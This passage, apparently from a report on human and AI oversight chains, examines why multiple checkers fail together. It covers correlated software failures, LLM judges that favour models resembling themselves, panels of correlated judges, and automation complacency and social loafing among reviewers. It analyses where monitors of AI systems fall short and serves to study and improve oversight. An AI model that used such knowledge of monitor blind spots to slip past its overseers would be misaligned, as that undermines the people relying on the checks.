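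Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 that this is not enough to make the versions fail independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, set out their argument. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of an input x, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on it. If two teams have no contact, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that turn up in use, this gives

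P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the product of the two average failure rates. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is positive unless every input is equally hard. So the two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even though neither team influenced the other. When one program fails, the input was probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

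The extra term can be much larger than the first. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, 99% of inputs are so easy that every program handles them, and the rest vary in difficulty. A single program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Multiplying the failure rates of two programs gives a joint rate of about 0.0034%, but the true rate is 0.37%. The second program therefore removes about a third of the failures, rather than the more than 99% that multiplying implies.

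In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the argument to teams that work by different methods, so that what is hard for one may be easy for another. Each method then has its own difficulty, θA and θB, and

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive if A and B tend to find the same cases hard, and negative if the cases that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. The formula also applies to two people checking an AI system, where "fail" means "miss the failure". The earlier result is the special case in which each case is as hard for one checker as for the other, so the covariance equals the variance.

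The head-CT study described earlier could not count bleeds that both the radiologists and the AI tool missed. The number of these also depends on the covariance. If the misses were independent, the expected number would be roughly five (33 × 29 ÷ 205, where 205 is the number of bleeds both found). If the same faint bleeds are hard for both, there were probably more.

### Two reviewers with opposite weaknesses

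Suppose an AI tool fails in two equally common ways. Sometimes it gives a result that is plainly wrong for one patient, and sometimes it drifts, causing errors that show only in the figures for many patients. A reviewer with clinical training misses 5% of the first kind and 45% of the second. A reviewer who is good with data but knows less medicine misses 45% of the first kind and 5% of the second. Each misses 25% on average, and multiplying the averages gives 25% × 25% = 6.25% for any pair of these reviewers.

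| Pair of reviewers | Both miss a wrong result | Both miss a drift | Both miss, overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two clinicians | 0.25% | 20.25% | 10.25% |
| Clinician and data analyst | 2.25% | 2.25% | 2.25% |

The covariance is plus four percentage points for the two clinicians and minus four for the mixed pair. The mixed pair lets through less than a quarter as many failures, although neither of its members knows more than either clinician.

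The hospital could also add more clinicians with the same knowledge. A third would lower the joint miss rate to 4.6%, and a fourth would lower it to 2.05%, just below the mixed pair's rate. If the hospital instead trained the two clinicians until each missed half as many failures of each kind, they would together miss 2.56%, still more than the mixed pair. An organisation that already has a clinician may therefore gain more from adding someone with different knowledge than from extensive extra training.

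Whether the mixed pair does better than two clinicians depends on how common each kind of failure is. If wrong results made up 90% of all failures, the two pairs would do equally well, and above 90% the two clinicians would do better. The harm each kind of failure does also matters, since a hospital might accept more misses overall to have fewer dangerous ones.

Experimental data show the same pattern. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) used results from students trained by psychologists to find faults in two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. Twenty-seven students read the code and thirty-six tested what the program did. In the second program, 15% of the code readers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers missed another.

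From these miss rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two rounds of code reading would leave 25.3% of the second program's faults undetected, and two rounds of testing would leave 32.9%. One round of each would leave 17.9%, less than the 21.7% expected if the two methods missed faults independently. Combining methods can be worthwhile even when the covariance is positive. In the first program, the two methods' weaknesses overlapped slightly, but one round of each would still leave fewer faults undetected than two rounds of reading (19.9% against 23.5%). These are predictions for pairs, based on individual students' results, and real signalling engineers might have different weaknesses.

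The mix of faults mattered here too. Testers were much better than readers at finding faults in the code for train routes, which made up a quarter of the planted faults. Littlewood and colleagues estimated that if such faults had made up half, two rounds of testing would have worked slightly better than one round of testing and one of reading.

All this assumes that one reviewer who notices a failure can stop it alone. Under a majority vote, two reviewers who miss the failure outvote the one who notices it, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out that using different methods can then make matters worse. Hiring a data analyst to spot drifts would not help if two clinicians could always outvote them.

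### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The best-known test of independence in software is John Knight and Nancy Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of the same program. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases and compared its answers with those of a program they presumed correct.

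Each version was very reliable on its own, but several versions failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied that these critics had misdescribed it (*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*).

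Multiple versions can still help, although people often cite the result as a reason not to bother with them. Knight and Leveson also worked out what would happen if the versions voted in groups of three. Littlewood and colleagues report that the groups were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions. Some groups, however, were considerably less reliable than some single versions. The average is encouraging for someone deciding whether to build such a system, but it doesn't show how reliable a particular system is. Likewise, knowing that second reviewers usually help in an oversight chain doesn't establish that this hospital's second reviewer does.

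Airbus used several versions of its flight-control software in the A320, A330 and A340. But Boeing decided against this for the 777, because keeping the teams writing each version apart would have meant restricting communication between software engineers and system engineers, which helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Overseers face the same trade-off. Two reviewers who never talk may make errors that are less related, but neither will learn what the other leaves unchecked.

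Most other organisations used to write only one version of a program, because several versions cost several times as much. Now that language models write programs cheaply, people have started experimenting with many versions again, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Language models have also made checkers cheap.

### When the checkers are language models

Many organisations now use one language model to judge another's output, and some have a panel of models from different companies vote. Whether a panel is safer than one judge depends on the covariance of the judges' errors. Several groups have measured something close to this since 2025.

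Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. When more accurate models were both wrong, they agreed more often, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

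These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often two models miss the same question. They still matter for oversight, because a judge with no answer key tends to accept an answer it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had given the same answer.

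Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are after allowing for their accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions, so high raw agreement doesn't show that two models are similar. Their measure is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). It uses the probabilities each model gives to the possible answers and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

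Nine judge models then marked free-text answers from other models without seeing the solutions. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' actual accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Choosing a judge from another company may not avoid this bias, because the judges also favored similar models outside their own family.

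Goel and colleagues also trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones. The stronger models gained more when the two models differed more, which fits the idea that a less capable supervisor can help if it knows things the stronger model doesn't. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

Later work turned to whole panels. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

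n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the expected rate would have been about 0.02%. The panel scored 72.0%, practically the same as the best single judge, and the best judge beat the panel on two other sets of questions. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

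This test counts an answer as wrong if it disagrees with the majority of a hundred people, and some of the sentences are ambiguous. That may explain part of the 9.1%, but it doesn't explain the correlation in general, because the nine judges were worth only two independent judges on another task, where the answers were fixed. Kohli also estimated that ten people would be worth four to six independent judges. That estimate can't detect blind spots that people share, because the ten people's answers were drawn at random from the same hundred people who defined the correct answer.

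More capable judges do not seem to solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of smaller models whose weights anyone can download was only 0.07.

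A much weaker judge can therefore be the better backup if its errors are less correlated with the first judge's. Two judges who each err on 8% of cases, with a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, both err on about 4.8% of cases. If a judge who errs on 34% of cases, as the smaller models roughly did, replaces one of them and the correlation falls to 0.07, both err on about 3.6%. But the mixed pair disagrees on about 35% of cases, compared with about 6% for the two strong judges, and somebody has to settle every disagreement. If nobody has the time or knowledge to do so, the strong pair is the better choice.

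Voting discards much of this benefit. Hossain and colleagues found that, on one of two tests, adding weaker judges gave the panel more independent information but a slightly lower score than the three leading models alone (91.5% against 93.3%). On the other test, the mixed panel did best.

A panel of correlated judges can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested judges of product data for online shops and found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only about 2.6 independent judges, yet the panel beat each of the 21. Judges from the same family had a correlation of 0.53 and judges from different families 0.34, so a new family added more than a new prompt. Kohli found almost no difference between same-family and different-family judges, so it probably isn't safe to assume that changing supplier will help without measuring the effect on the specific task.

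*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows most clearly how a vote can lose correct answers. A vote among fifteen models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, but only someone who knew Colombian law could have picked out which one.

Nearly all of these measurements come from questions with a few possible answers, and judges might fail together more or less often when they review long pieces of work. The measurements still show that agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) compares checkers that fail together to slices of cheese with their holes in the same places, and recommends treating unanimity in ambiguous or novel situations as a possible warning.

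### Why a regulator cannot simply multiply

If a regulator approves an AI tool because radiologists, a safety team and an auditor will all be watching it, the regulator is relying on the three to miss different things. Aviation regulators have long reasoned in a similar way. The US Federal Aviation Administration wants safety-critical parts of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, which is too long to test. Manufacturers can instead calculate the chance that a part and its backup both fail. If each has a 0.0001 chance of failing in some period, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.00000001.

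Downer objects that this calculation depends on how independent the two parts are, which nobody has measured. To measure it, engineers would have to test both parts together for long enough to see how often they fail together, which would take as long as the test the engineers were trying to avoid.

Manufacturers usually respond by making the two parts differently. Downer accepts that this improves safety but denies that it proves independence. Separate teams with the same professional background tend to arrive at similar designs. If a regulator orders them to differ, somebody must decide which differences count, such as whether thicker wires are enough or one part must work without wires. Even parts that differ in every required way still face the same conditions. A twenty-pound swan will strain any engine designed for four-pound birds. Likewise, an auditor and a hospital's safety team might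 use different methods but both test only for the failures that radiologists already know about.

According to Downer, aviation regulators' confidence actually comes from experience. They have extensive records of earlier aircraft and require new designs to closely resemble those aircraft. Regulators of newer technologies have fewer accidents to learn from and face faster change, so they have to rely more on the calculation, although they have less reason to trust it.

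A whole chain's failure rate can be measured if the target is modest. Littlewood and colleagues give a figure of about 4,600 trials without a failure to be 99% confident that a failure rate is no worse than one in a thousand. The hospital in the scanner example sees 50 bleeds a month. To confirm that its three checks together miss no more than 0.1%, it would need nearly eight years in which no bleed got past all three and the tool, the scanner and the staff's habits stayed the same. To rule out a miss rate of 1.1%, it would need about 420 bleeds, or between eight and nine months' worth, again with none getting past all three. In both cases, somebody would have to find the bleeds without relying on any of the three checks.

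## What operators must know, and why knowledge alone does not keep them watching

An operator can start to miss more of a system's errors without having forgotten anything. A radiologist might catch almost every bleed that the head-CT tool misses in its first week, but far fewer a year later, after watching the tool get thousands of scans right. Psychologists have studied this decline since the early 1990s, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms where the automation occasionally fails. Their results cast doubt on whether a training course can prevent these lapses.

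### Complacency, bias, tiredness and trust

Automation complacency means checking a reliable automated system less than its risk warrants, and so missing its failures. Automation bias affects what people decide rather than what they look at, and can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the operator does nothing because the system gave no warning. In a commission error, the operator follows wrong advice. A radiologist who skims a scan because the tool didn't flag it is being complacent. If the radiologist sees a faint film of blood but decides it can't be blood because the tool would have flagged it, that is automation bias.

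People also get worse at spotting rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watch for them, which psychologists call a vigilance decrement. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describe it as a separate problem that often accompanies complacency in automated work. A night guard watching a car-park camera can experience it without any automation. A break would help the guard, but it probably wouldn't make a complacent radiologist less complacent.

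Trust differs from complacency and is often reasonable. An operator who rarely checks a system isn't complacent if its failures are rare and harmless. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, point out that a heavy workload can draw people's attention away even from a system they distrust.

Researchers disagree about how to tell when someone is complacent. Some infer it only after a person has missed a failure. Merritt and colleagues find this approach somewhat circular, and it would also fail to identify an operator who never checks but has been lucky. Others compare how often people check with how often they ideally should, which requires working out the ideal rate.

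### Why checking stops paying

Before the update in the scanner example, the tool flags 78 of the hospital's 1,000 monthly scans and leaves 922 unflagged. Six of those 922, or about one in 154, show a bleed that the tool missed. Each of the twelve radiologists reads about 77 unflagged scans a month, so even one who searches them all perfectly will find a missed bleed only about once every two months.

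By contrast, 34 of the 78 alerts are false, and a radiologist who believed every one would soon notice the problem. Radiologists therefore learn from daily work to question the tool when it flags something and to believe it when it doesn't, although a missed bleed is much worse than a false alert. Radiologists who read unflagged scans carelessly also get little correction, because an overlooked bleed looks just like a clean scan until the patient gets worse.

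*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that this sort of learning harms performance. Forty people spent four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. The routine detected only some malfunctions, and the participants had to notice the rest. Its detection rate stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

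After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine noticed substantially fewer of its failures than people with the variable one. Gouraud and colleagues add that participants detected over 70% of malfunctions when they watched for them entirely by hand, but substantially fewer when they shared the job with automation and had other tasks to do.

The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task, and people detected failures very efficiently however reliable the routine was. This suggests that complacency is largely a way of dividing attention. People with several jobs put their effort where it seems to be needed, and Merritt and colleagues note that this may be rational when the automation is very reliable. If so, a hospital that wants its radiologists to search unflagged scans properly might gain more by giving them fewer scans per shift than by telling them to be more careful.

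But removing other work may not be enough to keep operators watching over a long shift. Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator study in which pilots with more automation and nothing to do thought more about unrelated matters instead of planning the flight ahead. Moving the display isn't a reliable fix either. Merritt and colleagues report that two attempts to eliminate complacency by moving the automated task to the centre of the screen failed.

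### Being told about failures and meeting them

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested how much it helps to warn operators that the system can fail. They had engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The students could check the aid's output by looking up tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

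The experimenters warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid failed to report two of ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the other half. Everyone then supervised the system for 100 minutes, during which the aid handled nine faults correctly and did not report the tenth.

| What happened in the test | Only warned about failures | Warned, and had met missed alarms |
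| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second missed alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 74% across both groups | 74% across both groups |

The students who had only heard the warning did nearly as well as the others at the second missed alarm, presumably because they had learned from the first what they hadn't learned from the warning. In a hospital, that first missed alarm would have left a patient's bleed untreated.

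As the last row shows, students from both groups followed the aid's wrong diagnosis at the final fault about equally often. Experiencing missed alarms had taught people to watch the system when the aid reported nothing, but not to check the aid's diagnoses. In an earlier experiment at the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues also describe, people who had encountered wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, but they didn't watch more closely when the aid reported nothing.

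Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had generally been more thorough all along. On the first nine faults, they looked up 89% of the readings relevant to checking the aid, compared with 49% for those who later followed the wrong diagnosis. However, a fifth of those who followed it had just looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong, so more checking wouldn't have helped them. The analysis included only 23 students, so these percentages are imprecise, although the gap at the first missed alarm is very large.

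In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, that simple practice doesn't overcome it, and that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias in individuals or teams. These conclusions sound more pessimistic than the spacecraft results but are compatible with them. People learn to rely on a system if it works whenever they practise with it, while practising with failures makes them more careful about the kind of failure they practised. Even then, about one student in five overlooked a missed alarm. The EU AI Act's rule that overseers should be aware of automation bias can't achieve much on its own if that awareness comes only from a warning.

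Merritt and colleagues later challenged how psychologists measure a person's tendency towards complacency. The standard questionnaire mainly asked how much people trusted machines such as cash dispensers. Among 475 people online, answers to new questions about monitoring predicted how often they said they would check an automated system under a heavy workload, and the old questionnaire added little to that prediction. The evidence is thin because nobody observed these people at work, but it suggests that asking radiologists how much they trust computers won't tell a hospital which of them are careful.

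### Doctors who check a chatbot

The older experiments used automation that monitored gauges. A language model answers almost any question in fluent prose, and it is less obvious which raw data a user should check its answers against.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician.

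Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That figure is an average over all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the errors did not affect scores on those three, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. The physicians' top choice was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group.

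The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead physicians after a 20-hour course, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group working without AI, so some of the 14 points may reflect the absence of good advice rather than automation bias, which is the pull of bad advice. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the age of the model, GPT-4o, matters little. The error rate matters more, because half of the cases contained an error, which gave each physician several chances to become suspicious. A model that is wrong once in fifty cases would give far fewer.

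People may also be poor judges of their own reliance on AI. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limitations and then worked through cases with a chatbot. They couldn't reliably tell when the chatbot had helped or misled them. A safety officer probably shouldn't depend on radiologists' own reports to learn whether they rely too much on the tool.

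Operators can also err by trusting too little. Medical Economics reports that people often override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and that highly trained experts are the most prone to this. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone. A general instruction to be sceptical could therefore worsen decisions by leading physicians to reject more good advice along with the bad. Gaube and colleagues describe the most demanding form of effective oversight as stepping in when outputs are wrong while relying on the system when it works well. To do that, an operator needs to know which outputs are likely to be wrong.

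### What explanations add

Explaining an AI system's outputs is one way to show operators which ones to suspect. Merritt and colleagues cite evidence that operators are more likely to become complacent when an automated aid doesn't explain its behaviour. But AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* covers a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which explanations did not clearly help clinicians when the model was wrong. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI model reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy to 61.7%. Accuracy was 63.9% when the model also explained its predictions, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers concluded that clinicians may not be able to act as a failsafe against flawed AI.

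An AI system's explanation of its own output is at best a dependent check, because whatever made the output wrong may make the explanation wrong too. The explanation becomes useful when it points the operator to evidence that doesn't depend on the system. For example, if a chatbot cites a particular blood test in a patient's record, the physician can look it up instead of relying on the chatbot's reasoning, however plausible.

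Explanations help less with omission errors, because a head-CT tool that finds nothing has no spot to highlight. It could still show which parts of the scan it examined or how close its score came to the alert threshold. A score just under the threshold might prompt the radiologist to look longer. But if the tool gives low scores to faint bleeds in elderly patients, those scores will only reassure the radiologist.

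### Skill that fades

Looking at the raw evidence helps only people who can still interpret it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues that overseers keep this ability through practice, that AI systems now do the work that used to provide that practice, and that better AI can therefore weaken oversight. In one of its examples, a lawyer spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and gradually becomes less able to sense what a contract has left out.

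However, weaker oversight doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Suppose a tool misses 12% of bleeds and radiologists catch 80% of those, so 2.4% of all bleeds go undetected. With a better tool that misses only 4%, the same 2.4% would go undetected if the radiologists' catch rate fell to 40%. Patients would be better off only if the catch rate stayed above 40%. But once the catch rate had fallen, the hospital could no longer safely switch the tool off.

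*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly measured lost skill. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured how often 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in colonoscopies done without AI. The rate was 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen, and 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, and that he suspected overreliance on AI was partly to blame.

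The comparison wasn't randomised, so something else may have changed between the two periods. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions the season, longer-term trends and the mix of patients. A change in the mix of patients seems especially plausible, because once a centre has AI, the patients doctors examine without it may differ from the rest. The Decoder adds that the study involved only one AI system. The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so even if AI caused the fall, the effect could be slight or very serious.

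The results from Budzyń and colleagues are also hard to apply to oversight, because the study measured how well doctors did with the AI off, while an operator usually has to catch the system's errors with it on. The two abilities are surely related, but a doctor could lose some of one and keep most of the other.

Experts quoted by The Decoder recommend regular practice without AI, just as pilots must occasionally fly without autopilot. In the head-CT example, the radiologists still read every scan, so they get plenty of practice as long as they read the unflagged ones properly. The risk of losing skill is greater where the tool reports normal scans by itself and radiologists see only the scans it passes on.

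### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, published its report on the crash in 2019.

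The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using its record of her earlier movement, so it didn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had also disabled the car manufacturer's built-in emergency braking to keep it from interfering with the test system.

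The operator had been looking at a mobile phone on and off throughout the trip and looked back at the road about a second before the impact. The Safety Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator hardly lacked knowledge, since any driver can recognise a person walking across a road, and the operator knew that watching for such things was the job.

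The Safety Board gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also criticised the layers above. Uber had cameras that recorded its operators, and supervisors could have reviewed the video to see who was looking at a phone, but they rarely did. Some months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The Safety Board found that Uber did not have adequate ways to deal with automation complacency. Arizona let companies test such cars without first submitting a plan to manage the risk of inattentive operators, and the Safety Board recommended that the state require one.

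The operator failed at an assigned job, watching the road, and there was little oversight above the operator. A supervisor who sampled the recordings every week might have noticed the phone use long before March, without knowing anything about how the car classified objects. An official who asked Uber how it kept its operators attentive would have needed even less technical knowledge. But both would have needed to know that people who watch reliable automation tend to stop watching, which psychologists had shown 25 years earlier.

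### What the radiologist needs

Knowing where the tool fails helps a busy radiologist choose which scans to look at longer. As a rough example, suppose 150 of the hospital's 1,000 monthly scans are of patients over eighty, and five of the 34 false alerts are on those scans. An unflagged scan of a patient over eighty had about a 0.7% chance of showing a bleed before the scanner update, and has about a 2.9% chance after it. For everyone else, the chance remains about 0.6%.

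Each radiologist sees too few of the AI's misses to notice the pattern, so someone has to tell them about it. A warning that the AI has been unreliable for patients over eighty since the scanner update would be far more useful than a warning that it can make mistakes.

Operators also need a way to check the evidence without starting from the tool's answer. A radiologist, for example, can read a head CT before checking whether the tool flagged it. The two readings are then closer to independent, and a radiologist who has already noted a film of blood may be less inclined to dismiss it if the tool didn't flag the scan. The hospital would lose little, because the tool could still move urgent scans to the front of the queue. But the radiologist would know that a scan at the front had probably been flagged, so this works best for scans further back.

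Practice should concentrate on the failures that radiologists rarely see in daily work. Each radiologist already sees several false alerts a month, but rarely a bleed that the tool missed. The hospital could slip old scans with known bleeds into the ordinary queue, unflagged, and reveal them as tests before anyone acts on the report. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. Two planted scans a month for each radiologist would raise the share of unflagged scans with a bleed from about one in 154 to about one in 32, and would add 24 readings for the whole department. The hospital would also learn how many such bleeds its radiologists catch, which it can't learn from the ordinary logs. But if the planted scans all predate the scanner update, they may give little practice with the bleeds that the tool has only now begun to miss.

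Finally, the radiologist needs to know when to escalate a problem to someone who can do more about it. A rule to report misses only in the month after a scanner change would fail if nobody told the radiologists about the change. A better rule is to report every bleed that the tool missed, however ordinary it seems, with the patient's age and the date. Before the update, each radiologist would write one short note every two months under this rule.

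All of this takes time. In an editorial on the study by Jabbour and colleagues, Rohan Khera and co-authors warned that the time pressure many clinicians face is likely to compound the errors that automation bias causes. Gaube and colleagues also warn against productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. If a hospital trains its radiologists well but then makes them read more scans per shift because the tool is supposed to save time, it may lose most of the benefit of the training.

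## What a second checker adds when someone else is already checking

A hospital worried about missed bleeds will probably consider having a second radiologist read every scan. Correlated errors limit how much this helps. Also, unlike an aircraft engine with a backup, a radiologist who knows that a colleague will read the same scan may look less carefully.

### Why two checkers may be worth less than two

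Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task when working in a group than when working alone. A radiologist who spends twenty seconds on a scan instead of thirty because a colleague will also read it is loafing in this sense, perhaps without noticing.

Diffusion of responsibility affects what people do about a problem. Two radiologists might both work hard and notice that the tool has been doing badly with elderly patients, but not report it because each assumes the other has told the safety officer.

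Correlated errors, by contrast, can arise between checkers who don't know about each other. Adding a reviewer with different knowledge reduces these errors but does little about loafing, and might make loafing worse by giving the other checkers another colleague to rely on.

Loafing can even be a rational choice. *Redundancy and Reliability*, an economic model of teams, assumes that each of n members chooses how much effort to make, and that more effort lowers the member's chance α of missing a failure. A failure that everyone misses costs B. One member's effort therefore matters only when all the others have missed the failure, which happens with probability αⁿ⁻¹. Each member settles where

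αⁿ⁻¹B + c′(α) = 0,

where c(α) is the cost of keeping one's miss rate down to α. The second term is negative, because a higher miss rate takes less effort. The model implies that each member misses more as the team grows.

How much a team gains from adding people depends on how much effort it takes to lower a miss rate. Suppose that each halving of a person's miss rate takes the same extra effort, and that someone working alone settles at a miss rate of 10%. Two colleagues would then settle at about 32% each and three at about 46% each, so the team would still miss 10% in both cases. If the relationship between effort and miss rate were different, a bigger team could do better or worse than one person. The model also leaves out that real radiologists care about doing their job well.

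### Pairs in the laboratory

In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an early test of whether a second person reduces automation bias. Students flew a simulated aircraft, alone or in pairs, with an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes 48 people working alone and 48 pairs. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. Gauges and a map showed what was actually happening, and the students knew these were accurate.

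On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. But students who had learned about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 compared with 3.84 for students with the ordinary training. Telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions made no clear difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each one. Nothing Skitka tried reduced the number of missed events.

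The experiment doesn't show why having a co-pilot helped so little. The co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to work through, and only the pilot could press the buttons. Some co-pilots may have been too busy to watch the gauges, and others may have noticed something and kept quiet.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, measured how often each person checked. Their 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. One of their three jobs was to watch an automated system that diagnosed and controlled the plant's reaction chambers. They had 144 opportunities to verify a diagnosis, each time by opening two readings. Some participants worked alone. Others shared this one job with a partner behind a partition and knew that only the pair's combined result would count.

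| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
| --- | --- |
| One person working alone | 112 |
| One person with a partner | 85 |
| Both partners combined | 125 |
| Two people who each check as often as someone alone (calculated) | 137 |

The last row assumes that the two people independently choose which diagnoses to check. The pairs left 19 diagnoses unchecked, compared with 32 for people working alone and about seven for the hypothetical pair who didn't loaf. Cymek and colleagues conclude that the pairs were no more reliable than one person, because the difference between 125 and 112 could easily be due to chance. But with so few participants, the study could also have missed a real advantage.

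The trend over time is more worrying. People with a partner checked slightly less as the session went on, while people working alone checked slightly more. The pairs were clearly ahead for roughly the first eight minutes, then lost most of their lead. Participants with a partner did not report feeling less motivated, so a manager probably could not have detected loafing by asking them about it.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments in which people monitored automation for failures, alone or with a partner. Participants who knew they had a partner and expected no feedback on their own performance found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair's combined result was no better than one person's. Participants who were told they would get individual feedback afterwards checked about as much as people working alone, and the pair then had an advantage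 over one person.

It is less clear that accountability works with professionals. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline-type pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and made some of them accountable for their performance. This had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, whichever group they were in, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

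### Sagan's guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that this could make the facilities less secure, partly because of what he called social shirking. Backup parts in engineering are usually unaware of each other, he wrote, while organisations rely on "backup systems that are aware of one another" (quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*).

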